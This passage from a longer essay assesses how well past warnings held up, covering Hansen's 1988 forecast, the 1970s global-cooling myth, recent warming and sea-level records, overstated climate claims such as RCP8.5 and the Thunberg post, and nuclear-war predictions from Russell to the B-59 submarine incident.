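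Scenario C shows a weakness in the forcing test. The oceans take decades to respond fully to a change in forcing, so the temperature keeps rising after the forcing levels off. Dividing this continued warming by the small change in forcing gives a ratio that is too high, even if the model is sound.

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who had criticised the 1988 forecast for years, commented under Schmidt's article that the study confirmed what had long been obvious, that Hansen's forecasts "ran hot". He did not blame Hansen for failing to foresee emissions, which he thought nobody could do. He had first complained in 2008 that observed temperatures fell outside the range of all three scenarios, and that other scientists would not admit that the forecast had overshot. By 2017 the observed warming was within that range, between Scenarios B and C, but Pielke is right that Scenario B ran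 hot. The forecast was therefore a poor guide for an engineer who wanted to know in 1988 how hot 2017 would be, but a much better one for a government that wanted to know how much warming it would avoid by cutting emissions, because that depends on the warming per unit of forcing.

### Did scientists in the 1970s predict an ice age?

People who distrust warnings about global warming often say that the same scientists had predicted an ice age a few years earlier, as US senator James Inhofe did in a 2003 Senate speech. If he was right, the accurate projections from the 1970s could be lucky exceptions in a field that mostly expected cooling.

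Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008), in *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, tested the claim by surveying scientific literature from 1965 to 1979. They searched the journals of the American Meteorological Society, *Nature* and the archive JSTOR for terms such as "global warming" and "global cooling", and followed up the references they found. They kept papers on climate change over decades to a century, or on its possible causes. They classed papers as warming if they pointed to a rise in temperature, cooling if they pointed to a fall, and neutral if they predicted no change, described influences in both directions without choosing between them, or stated that too little was known.

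They found 7 cooling papers, 20 neutral and 44 warming. Their list of papers by year also shows how the balance shifted:

| | Cooling | Neutral | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, 1965–73 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Papers, 1974–79 | 3 | 14 | 34 |
| Citations up to 1983 | 325 | 424 | 2,043 |

Up to 1973 the question was fairly open, and warming papers made up only half of a small literature. But cooling papers were never a majority, and the later papers leaned heavily towards warming. The cooling papers also received only 12% of the citations, nearly half of which went to a single paper.

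Most of the 44 papers counted as warming did not predict that the world would be warmer by a particular date. A paper that calculated the effect of doubling carbon dioxide counted as warming, and one that calculated the effect of man-made dust counted as cooling, because scientists generally accepted that both were increasing. A survey from 1977 is more direct evidence of opinion, and the 24 leading climatologists who took part collectively leaned towards slight warming. Two years later a panel of the US National Research Council, led by the climate modeller Jule Charney, estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and its report did not mention cooling.

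### The science behind the cooling papers

The scientists who wrote about cooling had good reasons. In 1963 the American climatologist J. Murray Mitchell, whose 1970 projection appears above, published temperatures from nearly 200 weather stations showing that the world had warmed until about 1940 and cooled since. Later work found that the cooling was mostly in the northern hemisphere, where most of the stations were, and that the southern hemisphere was warming.

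One possible cause was aerosols, fine particles from burning fuel, industry and dust. Many reflect sunlight and so cool the surface. Reid Bryson of the University of Wisconsin argued in 1968 that human pollution was enough to explain the cooling. Mitchell calculated that it was not, although he thought aerosols might overtake carbon dioxide in the future. In 1971 Rasool and Schneider calculated that a fourfold increase in aerosols could trigger an ice age. Their paper attracted nearly half of the cooling citations, and its projection was the only one of the 17 to show too little warming on both tests. Critics soon found that Rasool and Schneider had overestimated the cooling from aerosols and underestimated the warming from carbon dioxide.

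By 1978 scientists had largely settled whether cooling from aerosols or warming from greenhouse gases was stronger. Hansen and his colleagues modeled the particles from the 1963 eruption of Mount Agung, in Bali, and got a brief cooling of the right size and timing. They concluded that greenhouse gases had become the larger influence. The aerosol researchers were right that aerosols cool the climate, and climate scientists still usually attribute the pause in warming between about 1940 and 1970 to aerosols masking greenhouse warming.

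Other researchers were studying the natural cycle of ice ages. The Serbian engineer Milutin Milankovitch had proposed that slow, regular changes in the Earth's orbit and tilt start and end ice ages by altering how much sunlight reaches different parts of the planet. New dating of corals and of mud from the sea floor supported him, and in 1976 James Hays and two colleagues used the cycles to predict extensive ice in the northern hemisphere over the next several thousand years. They stated that their prediction left out the effects of burning fossil fuels.

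Leaving out the dates can make such work look like a warning of an imminent ice age. In 2003 James Schlesinger, a former US energy secretary, quoted a 1972 report by the National Science Board as saying that the present warm period should be drawing to an end. Peterson and colleagues pointed out that he had omitted the report's date for the next ice age, "some 20,000 years from now", and its statement that human interference had possibly, or even probably, already set the climate on a different path.

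### *Newsweek* and the recount

Much of the evidence for a cooling scare comes from the press. *Newsweek* published "The Cooling World" in April 1975, after a run of severe winters and at the height of the worry about food supplies. It reported an "almost unanimous" view that the cooling would reduce harvests for the rest of the century, and it discussed melting the Arctic ice by covering it with black soot. None of the four scientists quoted by name predicted the future climate. Three described the recent cooling, and one discussed climate and farming.

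Other journalists reported the opposite. In 1975 the *New York Times* ran one article that said major cooling might be ahead and another about a warming trend. People who remember reading in the 1970s about a coming ice age may well remember correctly, but a magazine article is poor evidence of what most climate scientists thought.

Kenneth Richard, who writes for the sceptical blog NoTricksZone, replied to Peterson and colleagues with a list of 285 papers that he said revealed a "consensus" on cooling. He argued that the scare had mainly been about the cooling already under way and its effects on weather and food, not about forecasts. Kirtley (2018) examined the list in *The 1970s Global Cooling Zombie Myth* and found that Richard had extended the period to cover 1960 to 1989, included papers that only described past cooling, and listed three papers twice. His list also contained about a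 quarter of the papers in the original survey, and he classed them all as cooling. He did not explain how he had searched, and he added no papers to the warming side.

Richard shows that scientists wrote a great deal about cooling, which is unsurprising because thermometers had recorded it. But he collected papers from only one side, so they cannot show which view was more common. His better evidence is a 1985 study by Stewart and Glantz, which he cites as evidence that most scientists in the early 1970s expected another ice age. Of the 20 papers from 1965 to 1973, ten were on warming and four on cooling, which does not support that claim, although 20 papers are too few to establish what most scientists believed.

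### The measurements since 2017

The retrospective test stopped at 2017, and the world has warmed considerably since then. The past 12 years have been the 12 warmest on record, and the past four the warmest of all, according to *State of the climate in 2026 gives new meaning* (2026), a press release from the UN's World Meteorological Organization. The average global temperature from January to September 2026 was about 1.47°C above the 1850–1900 average.

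November 2026 was much hotter still, at 2.05°C above the same baseline in ERA5, a European dataset that starts in 1940. It was the first month to pass 2°C. In *The first month above 2C*, Hausfather (2026) attributes much of the jump to a very strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that raises temperatures worldwide for a year or so. He estimates that El Niño and other short-term influences put November 0.59°C above the long-term trend, compared with 0.45°C in February 2016, at the peak of an earlier El Niño. Between those two months the trend rose by 0.34°C, which accounts for most of the difference in their temperatures. Long-term warming is now 1.4 to 1.5°C. This is the figure to compare with projections, because modellers did not try to predict the timing of each El Niño.

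Scientists disagree about whether long-term warming has sped up. Hausfather's *How not to detect warming acceleration* (2026) gives a rate of 0.18°C per decade from 1970 to 2012 and 0.35°C per decade (range 0.26 to 0.45) from 2012 to 2025. An acceleration is hard to detect because temperatures vary so much from year to year that a run of hot years can look like a change in the trend.

Foster and Rahmstorf, in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (2026), estimated the effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun, and subtracted them from the temperature record. The adjusted temperatures showed an acceleration with more than 98% confidence in all five datasets they used, while the raw temperatures did not show one at the usual 95% level. Their estimate of the current rate of warming depends on the shape of the line they fit. A smooth curve gives 0.25 to 0.29°C per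 decade, while two straight lines that meet in 2013 or 2014 give 0.34 to 0.42°C.

Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considers their methods generally sound but points out that nobody can remove natural swings perfectly, and that their statistical tests leave out this source of error. A later paper by Jin and Pu reported that the warming rate had doubled, to 0.40°C per decade in 2011–2025. Hausfather agrees that warming has sped up but objects that Jin and Pu's test would often find an acceleration in simulated climates that had none. Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist cited in *Big if True* (Sinclair, 2026), thinks it would take perhaps 30 years of data to be sure.

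Climate models also produce a speed-up in warming, so a real one would not show that they were wrong. Lenssen averaged many recent simulations and found warming of 0.18°C per decade in 2000–2012 and 0.30°C in 2013–2025. The most likely cause is that countries have cut their pollution, leaving fewer aerosols to reflect sunlight and mask warming. Foster and Rahmstorf cite an estimate that forcing from human activity grew by 0.4 watts per square metre in the 2000s and by 0.6 in the 2010s. If warming per unit of forcing stayed the same, this 50% increase in the growth of forcing would raise the rate from 0.18 to 0.27°C per decade. That is just inside Hausfather's range for the years since 2012 but well below his central estimate of 0.35°C. Natural variation could explain the rest, or the climate could be responding more strongly than the models suggest. None of these researchers thinks that warming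 has fallen behind the projections.

### Sea level

Sea-level rise provides a separate check on the projections, because it also depends on how oceans and ice respond to warming. Torbjörn Törnqvist and a colleague at Tulane University compared satellite measurements of sea level, which began in the early 1990s, with projections from the mid-1990s. In the university's announcement, Plaisance (2025), *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, Törnqvist said he was "quite amazed" at how good such crude projections turned out to be.

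According to heise online's *Climate change*, the IPCC's second report, from 1996, gave about 8 centimetres as the most likely sea-level rise over the next three decades, and satellites recorded about 9. But the report underestimated the water from melting ice sheets by about 2 centimetres. If the total was only 1 centimetre too low, the estimates for other contributions, such as the expansion of seawater as it warms, must have been about 1 centimetre too high combined. These opposite errors made the total look more accurate than the estimates behind it, as in Mitchell's projection of 1970.

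The projected rise also varies from place to place. In *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, Camargo filtered out natural swings and found that regional projections agreed with measurements, within their stated uncertainty, across 96% of the ocean. The projections tended to overestimate the water added by melting ice and other sources on land, the opposite of the error in the 1996 report. Projections of the ice sheets are therefore the least reliable part of the forecast. The ice sheets matter most for the distant future, because Greenland and Antarctica hold enough ice to raise the sea by tens of metres.

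## Where did climate warnings go beyond the science, or fall short of it?

Few people read the papers in which scientists project global warming. They hear about the results after the IPCC has weighed many papers in an official assessment, campaigners have picked out the findings they consider most urgent, and journalists have written the headlines. At each step, people can add a date to a warning, drop a condition or make it more severe.

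### The claim that humanity had five years

On 21 June 2018 Greta Thunberg, then a little-known Swedish schoolgirl, wrote on Twitter that, according to a top climate scientist, climate change would "wipe out all of humanity" unless people gave up fossil fuels within five years. People still quote the post as a failed prophecy of extinction.

The scientist was James Anderson, a Harvard chemist whose research had helped bring about the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. McMahon's Forbes article, *We Have Five Years To Save Ourselves From Climate Change*, reported on a talk Anderson gave in Chicago that January. According to the article, he said the chance of any permanent ice remaining in the Arctic after 2022 was "essentially zero". He also said recovery was all but impossible unless, within five years, people transformed industry on the scale seen in the Second World War, removed carbon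 from the atmosphere and reflected sunlight away from the poles. The main harm he described was the loss of Greenland's ice sheet, which would raise the sea by seven metres. The words "save ourselves" in the headline suggest a danger greater than lost coastlines, but the article does not mention human extinction.

The extinction claim came from Grit Post, a small news website that rewrote the Forbes article a month later. Grit Post claimed in its headline that humans would go extinct if they did not fix climate change by 2023. Thunberg copied the opening sentence of the Grit Post article and linked to the article. Anderson told FactCheck.org, for its article *Viral Posts Distort Greta Thunberg Tweet Warning About Climate Change* (2023), that this was "a total distortion" and that he would never make such a statement.

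Critics then changed the claim again. Snopes, a fact-checking website, found that Thunberg deleted her post some time after 7 March 2023. Within days the activist Charlie Kirk shared a headline that said she had predicted the end of the world in 2023. Her post had given a five-year deadline for action but no date for the extinction. National Review, a conservative American magazine, later attributed Grit Post's sentence to Anderson.

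Taken literally, Thunberg's post has not been proved wrong, because people kept burning fossil fuels and she gave no date for extinction. It was a bad warning because it had no basis in what Anderson had said. His own claim about Arctic ice can be tested, and its date was too early. He told the Associated Press that he had said only that the floating ice would be gone by 2022 at the current rate of loss. Forbes quoted him in stronger words, and nobody else reported the talk, so it is hard to know which version is right, but both were wrong about the date. According to Forbes, he said that 75 to 80% of the permanent ice had melted in 35 years. At that average pace, the rest would have lasted until about 2027 to 2030, so it would have had to melt faster to be gone by 2022. Anderson later explained that Greenland's ice protects the last 15 to 20% of the floating ice.

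James Hansen, the NASA scientist behind the 1988 forecast, had also seen people confuse a deadline for action with a date for disaster. In 2005 he said that the world needed to put its emissions on a different path within ten years. He meant that later changes would otherwise be out of human control. Some years afterwards, a young woman told him that she tended to discount global warming because she had heard that disaster was five or ten years away and little had changed. Deadlines like Hansen's are also hard to check, because a point of no return can pass without any visible change.

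### Dates that passed

Other warnings did put a date on the harm. In 1982 Mostafa Tolba, the head of the United Nations Environment Programme, warned of an environmental catastrophe by 2000, with devastation "as complete, as irreversible, as any nuclear holocaust". No such catastrophe happened. The Charney panel's 1979 report on carbon dioxide, written before the IPCC existed, had not predicted a catastrophe by the end of the century.

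The best-documented failed warnings were about Arctic sea ice. Peter Wadhams, a Cambridge physicist who had studied the ice for decades, said in 2011 that it would be gone in summer by 2015. In 2012 he said 2015 or 2016, and in 2016 he said 2017 or 2018. He allowed for about a million square kilometres to survive in "nooks and crannies", which is also the usual scientific threshold for an ice-free Arctic. In 2025 the ice shrank to 4.6 million square kilometres at its smallest, according to NSIDC's *Arctic sea ice has reached minimum extent for 2025* (2025).

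The IPCC's assessments gave much later dates than Wadhams did for the loss of Arctic summer sea ice. RenewEconomy's *All gone by 2015?* compared his prediction with the IPCC's 2007 report, where some projections showed late-summer ice almost disappearing in the latter part of the 21st century. By 2013 the IPCC thought the Arctic would probably be reliably ice-free in summer by mid-century if emissions stayed high, according to the blog Climate Lab Book.

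Wadhams relied partly on a regional model built by another researcher, Wieslaw Maslowski. Newspapers made such results look more official than they were. In December 2013 the Guardian attributed a 2016 date for ice-free Arctic summers to scientists working for the US Navy. Carbon Brief's *Could Arctic summers be sea ice-free in three years' time?* (2013) traced the date to an older and simpler model and found that it was not the Navy's forecast.

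Several climate scientists criticised Wadhams's 2016 prediction in Science Feedback's *Analysis of "Next year or the year after"* (2016). They accepted that the ice was shrinking somewhat faster than most models had projected. But natural swings alone could move the first ice-free summer by about two decades, so nobody had good grounds for naming a particular year or two. Two of the reviewers feared that people would lose trust in all climate scientists when the ice survived. The long decline that the assessments described has continued, and the 19 smallest summer minimums in the satellite record all occurred in the last 19 years.

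### The highest-emission scenario

Scientists also overstated how bad the future was likely to be in their own papers, mainly through their use of one scenario, RCP8.5. It was the highest of four pathways of future greenhouse gas levels that researchers published in 2011 for climate modellers to share. It assumed no climate policy and a roughly fivefold increase in coal use, with radiative forcing reaching 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100. In its 2013 report, the IPCC projected that this scenario would lead to about 4.3°C of warming by the end of the century.

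The designers of RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario, placed it at about the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then available, so they regarded it as a bad case. But many researchers called it "business as usual", as if it were the expected result without further climate policy. A study of floods or harvests that used it this way could have correct physics and still mislead readers about what was likely to happen. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

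The dispute began in earnest in 2017, when Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued that the return to coal assumed in RCP8.5, the worst-case scenario, was exceptionally unlikely. In 2020 Hausfather and Peters urged scientists to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one. The same year, *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) defended the scenario, arguing that its cumulative emissions so far were within 1% of the actual total and that it was the best match up to mid-century. The first point is weak because the pathways had had little time to diverge, and the second depended on projections of future energy use. Over the past decade, actual emissions have been closer to RCP4.5, one of the two middle pathways.

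The designers of the scenarios have now dropped it. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, set out seven new scenarios for the IPCC's next assessment and wrote that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible". Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model:

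| Scenario | CO2 emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | Total CO2, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old) | 126 | 7,600 | 4.7°C |
| High (new) | 55 | 3,820 | 3.3°C |
| Medium (new) | 34 | 2,814 | 2.9°C |
| Very low (new) | −6 | 310 | 1.6°C |

Anyone who treated SSP5-8.5 as the expected future was assuming about 60% more warming than in the medium scenario, which keeps the policies of 2025 in place.

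In May 2026 President Trump wrote that the UN's "top climate committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) point out in *Factcheck* that the IPCC neither designed nor retired the scenario, RCP8.5, and that a scenario is not a forecast. The last point is a good defence of the people who built RCP8.5, but not of the researchers who presented it as the expected future.

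Researchers still disagree about whether the world avoided RCP8.5 or was never heading there. Hausfather, Peters and Forster argue that RCP8.5 was never likely, but that there has been real progress. They estimate that the current course leads to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, compared with an average of about 3.5°C in the no-policy scenarios in the IPCC's database. They therefore credit policy and cheaper technology with a reduction of about 0.7°C, rather than the full 1.7°C between RCP8.5 and the current course.

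Pielke, in *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, gives much less credit to policy. He compares people who say policy averted the danger to a father who projects his son's teenage growth spurt forward, fears the boy will be nine feet tall, and credits a good diet when he stops at six foot two. He argues that RCP8.5 needed far more coal than the world's proven reserves and assumed that solar panel prices would fall more slowly than they had for decades. He also says that the other scenarios of that generation assumed a return to coal. If so, the average of 3.5°C may also be too high, and the 0.7°C of progress too generous. But global emissions had risen by 30% in the decade before 2011 and coal use by nearly half, and government subsidies helped to make solar power cheaper. Pielke has the better case on coal, but the effect of those policies can only be estimated.

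Very high warming is still possible. The medium scenario's 2.9°C is a central estimate, with a range of 2.2 to 3.9°C, because scientists do not know exactly how strongly the climate will respond. In the same scenario, there is a one-in-four chance that warming will exceed 4°C by 2150. The designers also had to drop their most hopeful pathways, because emissions did not fall after 2020 and some overshoot of 1.5°C now seems unavoidable.

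### Too much caution

Some researchers think that climate scientists understate dangers more often than they exaggerate them. In a 2013 article, *Climate Change Prediction*, the historian Keynyn Brysse and three colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They suggested that professional culture is the cause. Scientists value restraint and moderation, so they demand stronger proof of a dramatic result than of a reassuring one, and raising a false alarm risks more embarrassment than understating a danger.

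The IPCC's 2007 report projected 18 to 59 centimetres of sea-level rise by the 2090s, but this range left out any future rapid change in the flow of ice sheets such as West Antarctica's, because the models of the time could not calculate it. The report stated the omission, but a reader who saw only the numbers would have missed the most dangerous part of the problem.

The wider record supports Brysse and colleagues' claim of excessive caution for ice but not for temperature. Arctic summer ice shrank faster than most models projected, and the 1996 assessment included too little ice-sheet meltwater in its sea-level estimate. Early temperature projections were roughly right, and several overestimated the warming. Brysse and colleagues acknowledged some over-predictions, and they chose their cases instead of sampling predictions at random. Scientists therefore seem to be too cautious where the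 physics is poorly understood, so adding a fixed correction to every assessment would be a mistake.

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp of Cambridge and ten colleagues called the possibility of "worldwide societal collapse or even eventual human extinction" from climate change "a dangerously underexplored topic". They proposed research on how warming might cause mass deaths through famine, extreme weather, war and disease, and on how one failure might set off others. For example, drought might ruin harvests in several exporting countries at once, and higher food prices might then bring down governments far away. They did not estimate the probability of extinction, but argued that a risk can be severe enough to deserve study even if it is unlikely. In *Climate catastrophe*, Davidson and Kemp later made a longer case for picturing the worst outcomes.

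Matthew Burgess, Ritchie and Pielke replied that extreme scenarios already receive too much attention. In *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, Pielke complained that some people wanted to focus on them even more. The heavy use of RCP8.5 is good evidence for their view, but the two sides are partly talking about different things. A researcher can use RCP8.5 to calculate wheat yields in 2100 without considering how countries short of food would treat each other. Researchers may well be doing too many studies of implausible emissions and too few of how societies break down at 3°C.

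### Extinction in the assessments

The IPCC does not project human extinction under any scenario in its latest assessment, completed in 2023. It warns of deaths from heat, hunger and disease, and of places that would become very hard to live in. For a given amount of warming, it rated the risks higher than in earlier assessments. Jim Skea, who became the IPCC's chair that year, told the German magazine *Der Spiegel* that the world would not end if warming passed 1.5°C, though it would be more dangerous. He also said that constant talk of extinction paralyses people.

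Hansen, one of the most alarmed of the leading climate scientists, has gone further than the IPCC. When the air is as warm as the skin, the body can lose heat only by sweating. If the air is so hot and humid that even a wet thermometer reads above 35°C, sweating no longer cools the body enough, and a healthy person dies even in the shade. Hansen calculated that burning all the world's fossil fuels would bring such conditions to some regions for part of the year, and he imagined a planet eventually without people. But his scenario required carbon dioxide at four to eight times its pre-industrial level, compared with about one and a half times today, and it would take centuries. He also ruled out a runaway warming like that of Venus on any timescale that matters to humans. His work therefore does not support claims that humans will go extinct within a few years or decades.

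### Lomborg and Gates

Bjorn Lomborg (2025), a Danish political scientist, argued in a newspaper column that fifty years of failed alarms should make people doubt the present one. He cited a study of almost a hundred predictions of environmental doom. Two-thirds had passed their predicted dates, and all of those had proved false. He accepts that climate change is a real problem but thinks that fear has led governments to adopt wasteful policies and that they should spend more on clean energy research.

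His examples are mainly *The Population Bomb*, *The Limits to Growth* and a UN official's ten-year deadline from 1972, none of which is a climate assessment. Famous predictions are also a poor sample of what scientists think. In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) found that forecasts of climate catastrophe that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online, and that scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other people did.

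Lomborg's strongest evidence is that deaths from floods, droughts, storms and wildfires have fallen from about half a million a year in the 1920s to fewer than 9,000. The decline shows how well richer societies can protect themselves. However, a few famines in China and the Soviet Union account for most of the 1920s deaths, and his list leaves out heat, the hazard most directly tied to warming. Researchers estimate that heat killed more than 60,000 people in Europe in the summer of 2022. He also cites a projection that the world will produce 49% more food in 2050 than in 2010 even with severe climate change, compared with 51% more without it. This is good evidence against predictions of global famine by 2050, but it does not cover later decades or the kind of chain reaction that worries Kemp.

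Two days after Lomborg's column, Bill Gates published a memo, *Three Tough Truths About Climate*, in which he wrote that climate change would be serious but "will not lead to humanity's demise". He thought a doomsday outlook had made people focus too much on near-term emissions targets, and he wanted more money spent on health and farming in poor countries. The economist Jeffrey Sachs replied that reducing poverty and limiting warming did not have to compete. The climate scientist Michael Mann thought Gates had his priorities backwards, because warming is itself a grave threat to poor countries. Trump announced that Gates had admitted to being wrong about climate change, which Gates called a gigantic misreading. Sachs and Mann disputed Gates's priorities, but the IPCC's assessments do not contradict what he wrote about extinction.

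## Does the absence of nuclear war show that the warnings were wrong?

Scientists can check a warning about global warming year by year, but a nuclear war either happens or it doesn't. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki in August 1945, though many serious people expected that someone would. Whether the decades since then prove them wrong depends on what they predicted and how high they thought the risk was.

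### What the warners predicted

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, a leader of the campaign against nuclear weapons, wrote in 1951 that, unless something unforeseeable occurred, the century would end in human extinction, a return to barbarism, or a single world government. In February 1958 he gave humanity an even chance of existing in forty years, according to a news report reprinted in the International Socialist Review (1958). He added that mankind would be wiped out sooner or later unless America and Russia banned the hydrogen bomb. In a letter, Russell (1959) corrected a misquotation, saying that he had called extinction as likely as survival, not more likely.

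Russell soon became gloomier. In October 1961 he told a rally in London that they would be lucky if any of them were alive in a year. The Cuban missile crisis came in October 1962, when the United States blockaded Cuba to force the Soviet Union to remove its nuclear missiles. In Playboy's *Bertrand Russell* (1963), the interviewer reminded him of the rally and asked whether he wanted to revise his estimate. Russell replied that the world had been extremely lucky so far, and put the odds at "about three to one against survival" to the end of the century.

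Mueller (2018) collects other examples in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a scientist, said that several nuclear bombs were certain to explode within a decade. Hans Morgenthau, whose flat prediction from 1979 appeared earlier, also held that nothing could be done to prevent a strategic nuclear war. The American writer Jonathan Schell allowed for a better outcome in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), arguing that people would either end human life or rise up and rid the world of nuclear weapons.

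| Warning | Deadline | Condition | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, 1951: extinction, barbarism or world government | 2000 | Unless something unforeseeable occurs | None of the three |
| Russell, 1958: even chance of survival | About 1998 | Ban the hydrogen bomb | Survival without a ban |
| Snow, 1960: several weapons certain to go off | 1970 | None | None went off except in tests |
| Russell, 1963: three to one against survival | 2000 | None stated | Survival |
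| Morgenthau, 1979: strategic nuclear war | None | None | No war so far |
| Schell, 1982: extinction or disarmament | None | Abolish the weapons | Neither so far |

Snow was wrong. Morgenthau sounded just as sure, but he named no date, so no number of years without nuclear war could refute him. Schell's warning is conditional, because he thought people would survive only if they abolished nuclear weapons. Governments have cut their arsenals since 1982 but have not abolished them, and Schell did not say how long they could put that off.

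Russell (1967) claimed in *The Last Essay* that the next serious war was practically certain to exterminate the human race. The absence of nuclear war doesn't test this claim, because the claim is about what would happen if a war occurred. Russell was also inconsistent about how severe the war would be. In the 1963 interview, he estimated that it would kill at least half the people of America and Russia and everyone in Britain and Western Europe. That minimum toll would be worse than any catastrophe in history but would leave most of the world's population alive.

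### The arithmetic of survival

We can convert Russell's odds into a yearly risk. If the chance of war is the same every year, *p*, then the chance of avoiding war for *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 25% chance of surviving the 37 years from 1963 to 2000 implies a risk of about 3.7% a year. His even odds of 1958 imply 1.7%, so his estimate of the yearly danger had roughly doubled in five years. Both figures are for extinction, so the risk of nuclear war must be at least as high, and higher if some wars would leave survivors.

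The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and from then on two hostile powers could attack each other with nuclear weapons. The table shows what 77 years without a nuclear war imply for four possible levels of risk. The third column shows how likely each level is for someone who first gave each a 25% chance and then took the 77 years into account.

| Yearly risk | Chance of no war, 1949–2026 | Credence after 77 years | Chance of war in the next 50 years |
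|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 62% | 5% |
| 1% | 46% | 31% | 39% |
| 3% | 10% | 6% | 78% |
| 10% | 0.03% | 0.02% | 99% |

The 77 years without nuclear war almost rule out a yearly risk of 10%. At 3%, avoiding war for that long would have taken a good deal of luck, and at Russell's 3.7% the chance of doing so is about 6%. But at 1% the chance is about even, so the absence of war is little evidence against a 1% yearly risk, which is still frightening. Someone who began by thinking yearly risks of 10%, 3%, 1% and 0.1% equally likely would still put the chance of a nuclear war in the next fifty years at about 20%. That estimate depends on the starting credences, and it would be much lower for someone who began by thinking 0.1% far more likely than the rest.

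Mueller writes that none of the feared nuclear disasters has materialised, and concludes that people have either been the luckiest in history or exaggerated the risks. The table shows a third possibility, that the risk was real but avoiding war took only ordinary luck. If the risk was 1% a year, the chance of avoiding war for this long was about 50%. Mueller's argument counts against Snow and anyone else who thought war probable within a decade, but not against the more moderate warnings.

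The risk can't really have been constant, of course. As the cryptographer Martin Hellman recounts, President Kennedy later estimated the odds of war during the Cuban crisis at somewhere between one in three and even. Suppose they were even in 1962 and that the risk was only 0.1% in each of the other 76 years. The chance of no war is then 0.5 × 0.999⁷⁶, which is 46%, exactly what a steady 1% gives. The two histories have very different implications for next year, when the risk would be 0.1% in one and 1% in the other, and counting peaceful years cannot separate them. (The count is a still weaker guide to extinction, since only survivors can make it.)

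### Prudence or luck

The answer depends partly on why war did not happen. *Atomic Obsession* (Mueller, 2009) argues that nuclear weapons had at best a quite limited effect on history, and Mueller holds that the superpowers never came close to using them. In his view, leaders who had lived through the Second World War did not need the bomb to make them avoid a third. He cites the historian Vojtech Mastny, who concluded from the documents that nuclear deterrence was irrelevant because the Soviet Union did not want to start a major war. Soviet war plans always had NATO attacking first. George Kennan, the American diplomat who devised the policy of containing the Soviet Union, also thought that Soviet leaders would not have attacked Western Europe even without a nuclear deterrent.

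Mueller can also point to failed warnings about the spread of nuclear weapons. Kennedy said in 1960 that 10, 15 or 20 countries might be able to make them by the 1964 election. Five had tested one by the end of 1964, and nine have them today. Mueller argues that few governments want the weapons because they are expensive, hard to make and provoke a country's neighbours.

In *Dismissing Doomsday*, a review of the book, DeGroot recalls asking students in a course about the atom bomb when the world had come closest to nuclear war. Most named the Cuban missile crisis or the Yom Kippur War of 1973. One burst out "NEVER!", arguing that no nation would be stupid enough to use such weapons.

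One problem with this argument is that a war could start without a government deciding on one. Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, studied accidents and false alarms in the American nuclear forces for *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He had expected the forces to fit the theory that good training and backup systems can make dangerous technologies very safe. He concluded that their near-misses better fitted a rival theory, that complicated, fast-moving systems will sooner or later fail in ways nobody foresaw. The French political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that people who study nuclear crises give too much credit to leaders' control of events and too little to luck, by which he means cases in which something other than that control prevented an explosion.

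To show why near-misses matter, Hellman compares each year to the toss of a weighted coin, where heads means nuclear war. If the coin lands flat on tails every time, heads is probably very unlikely. If it sometimes teeters on its edge first, heads is more likely than the run of tails alone would suggest, and Hellman thinks it teetered in 1962. But in every near-miss, something also stopped the harm. A near-miss supports Mueller if whatever stopped the harm would work nearly every time, and Sagan and Pelopidas if it might easily have been absent.

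### The submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines left for Cuba on 1 October 1962, each carrying one torpedo with a nuclear warhead. The Americans hunting them did not know about the warheads, so Kennedy's odds cannot have included this danger. On 27 October, American ships surrounded one of the submarines, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface. The crew had heard nothing from outside for two days, their batteries were running down, and the heat was close to unbearable.

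*The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) includes the account of Vadim Orlov, who led the radio interception team on board. According to Orlov, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper and shouted that they would blast the Americans and die without disgracing the navy. Savitsky then regained his self-control, consulted the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and decided to surface. This differs from popular versions, in which Arkhipov saves the world by refusing his consent.

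Two other officers describe a second, more dangerous moment, after the submarine had surfaced. Peace News, a British pacifist paper, summarises their accounts from the historian Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*. An American aircraft flew low over B-59 with a searchlight, fired tracer bullets close to it and dropped blinding flares. Savitsky thought he was under attack, hurried below and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. The signals officer, following him down, got stuck in the tower with his searchlight. Arkhipov, still above, saw that an American destroyer was flashing an apology and called down to stop the preparations.

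The National Security Archive (2022), a Washington research group that has collected documents on the episode for two decades, gives a slightly different version, based on an interview with the captain of one of the other submarines, in which the signals officer was blocking the ladder, Savitsky could not get down, and his order never reached the man in charge of the torpedo. None of the officers who described the order saw what happened between Savitsky and Arkhipov on the tower. Arkhipov was there, but in his one public talk about it, in 1997, he said only that a captain in that position could have dived and assumed he was at war. He used the word "nuclear" only when referring to a newspaper headline, and he considered the press story an attempt to defame the navy.

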